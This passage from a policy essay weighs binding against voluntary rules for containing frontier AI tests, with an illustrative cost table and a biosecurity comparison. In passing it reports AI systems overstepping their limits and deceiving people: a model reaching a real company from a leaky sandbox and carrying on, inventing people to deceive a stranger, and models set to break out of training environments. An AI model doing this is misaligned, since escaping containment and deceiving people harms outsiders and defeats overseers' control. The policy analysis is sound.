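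The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for binding rules on the democratic ground that the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from a public body's. A company that sincerely believes its sandbox is secure will see no reason to stop. The committee wants British law to cover training and containment, but accepts that companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, so it is also gathering evidence on a possible global convention in 2027.

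AISI and the American agencies prefer voluntary practices that can later become standards. AISI wants to contribute what it has learned from three years of testing to an effort that includes the developers, who know most about how their systems work. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST expects its October practices could strengthen public confidence in AI development, and that it may add to them in later phases. This approach suits a field whose best practice changed completely within one summer, but its weakness is that no one is obliged to turn the practices into standards.

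The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the promises companies made at the White House on similar grounds. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes that laboratories can choose an auditor who doesn't need a government licence, and argues that the FTC could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. It fears that rules written in advance would be too prescriptive and harm innovation. But it also questions how long a voluntary arrangement can last, and complains that companies can't tell when the government may intervene.

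Virkkunen thinks the AI Act already gives Europe the binding rules it needs. The Commission argues that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Virkkunen has sent questions about security, and guidance on how outside evaluations should work, to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

Several experts interviewed by Soares are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the powers exist but thinks the office using them needs more money, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin wants regulators to specify what they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company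 has fixed a safety problem. If the Commission did this, Virkkunen's position would be much stronger, at least for models a company plans to sell in Europe.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees the incidents as engineering failures. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He attributes the rogue agents to leaky sandboxes, according to a summary in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, but he didn't sign their letter.

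The two sides are closer on testing than this suggests. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If poor engineering caused the incidents, better engineering could prevent many of them, which supports the claim that testers know what to require. Whether the law should require better engineering is a separate question. Governments regulate wiring and bridges without believing that either threatens humanity. LeCun's explanation is also incomplete, because a leaky sandbox explains how Mythos 5 could reach a real company in Anthropic's tests, but not why the model kept going as evidence accumulated that the company was real.

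### Whether strict rules would reduce testing

A strict rule could make people less safe if it led to fewer tests and left dangers undiscovered. After AISI's incident, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute had been set up precisely to identify new behaviour and share the findings. AISI did learn from the badly contained test that Mythos 5 might invent people to deceive a stranger. If a rule had made that test too expensive to run, ordinary users might have encountered the behaviour first.

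The earlier example can include this worry. Suppose a test is worth 60 to everyone together because it reveals a danger in time, but the laboratory that runs it gets only 8 of this.

| What the laboratory does | Result for the laboratory | Result for everyone, including the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without containment | 8 − 6 = 2 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Tests with containment | 8 − 10 = −2 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
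| Doesn't test | 0 | 0 |

Without a rule, the laboratory tests without containment and gains 2. If the law requires containment for every test, the laboratory does better by not testing, and everyone together loses the 20 they would otherwise have gained, so the objection succeeds with these numbers.

But the objection depends on the laboratory gaining less from the test than containment costs. If the test were worth 12 to the laboratory, it would pay for containment, run the test and still gain 2. The objection also depends on the law letting the laboratory skip the test. A government could require both the test and containment, or pay the laboratory slightly more than 2 to run the test safely, and everyone together would then gain 50. Finally, the objection depends on a contained test finding much less than an open one. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that this isn't always true, because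 the Astra models showed very advanced abilities offline.

These assumptions are doubtful for frontier developers, who need to know what their models can do before they sell them. Laws can also push them to test. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess serious risks, and Australia plans to make them accept independent evaluations. OpenAI's stricter containment has even led to a kind of additional testing in which teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its training environment.

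The objection is more convincing for independent evaluators. Nobody requires them to run dangerous tests, and a small non-profit might give up if it had to build an air-gapped laboratory first. Free software such as Inspect, or a common fund, could allow such organisations to continue testing.

The pause at AISI gives some evidence of how much testing time labs lose to safeguards. The institute lost about nine weeks of its most dangerous testing, but it spent much of that time on changes that it won't have to make again. The pause is therefore better evidence of the time lost in introducing safeguards than in keeping them.

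There seems to be no study of whether containment rules reduce AI testing, but there is a comparison in biology. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States imposed strict security rules on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined the effects on published work on anthrax and Ebola. The numbers of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The government was also spending far more on defence against biological weapons in those years, so the field might have shrunk without the extra money. Containment rules could similarly make AI tests more expensive while leaving their number about the same, if somebody is willing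 to pay the extra cost.

Fines could also discourage laboratories from searching their old records. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended extending "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. Piper Alderman notes that the government left these protections out of its November announcement, though it had accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

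Researchers would get better evidence by counting high-risk evaluations before and after a rule takes effect, separately for developers and independent evaluators. They would also need to know which dangers had been found only through tests that the rule would forbid. Australia hasn't yet set a starting date for its law, so its government still has time to find out how much testing companies do before the law takes effect.
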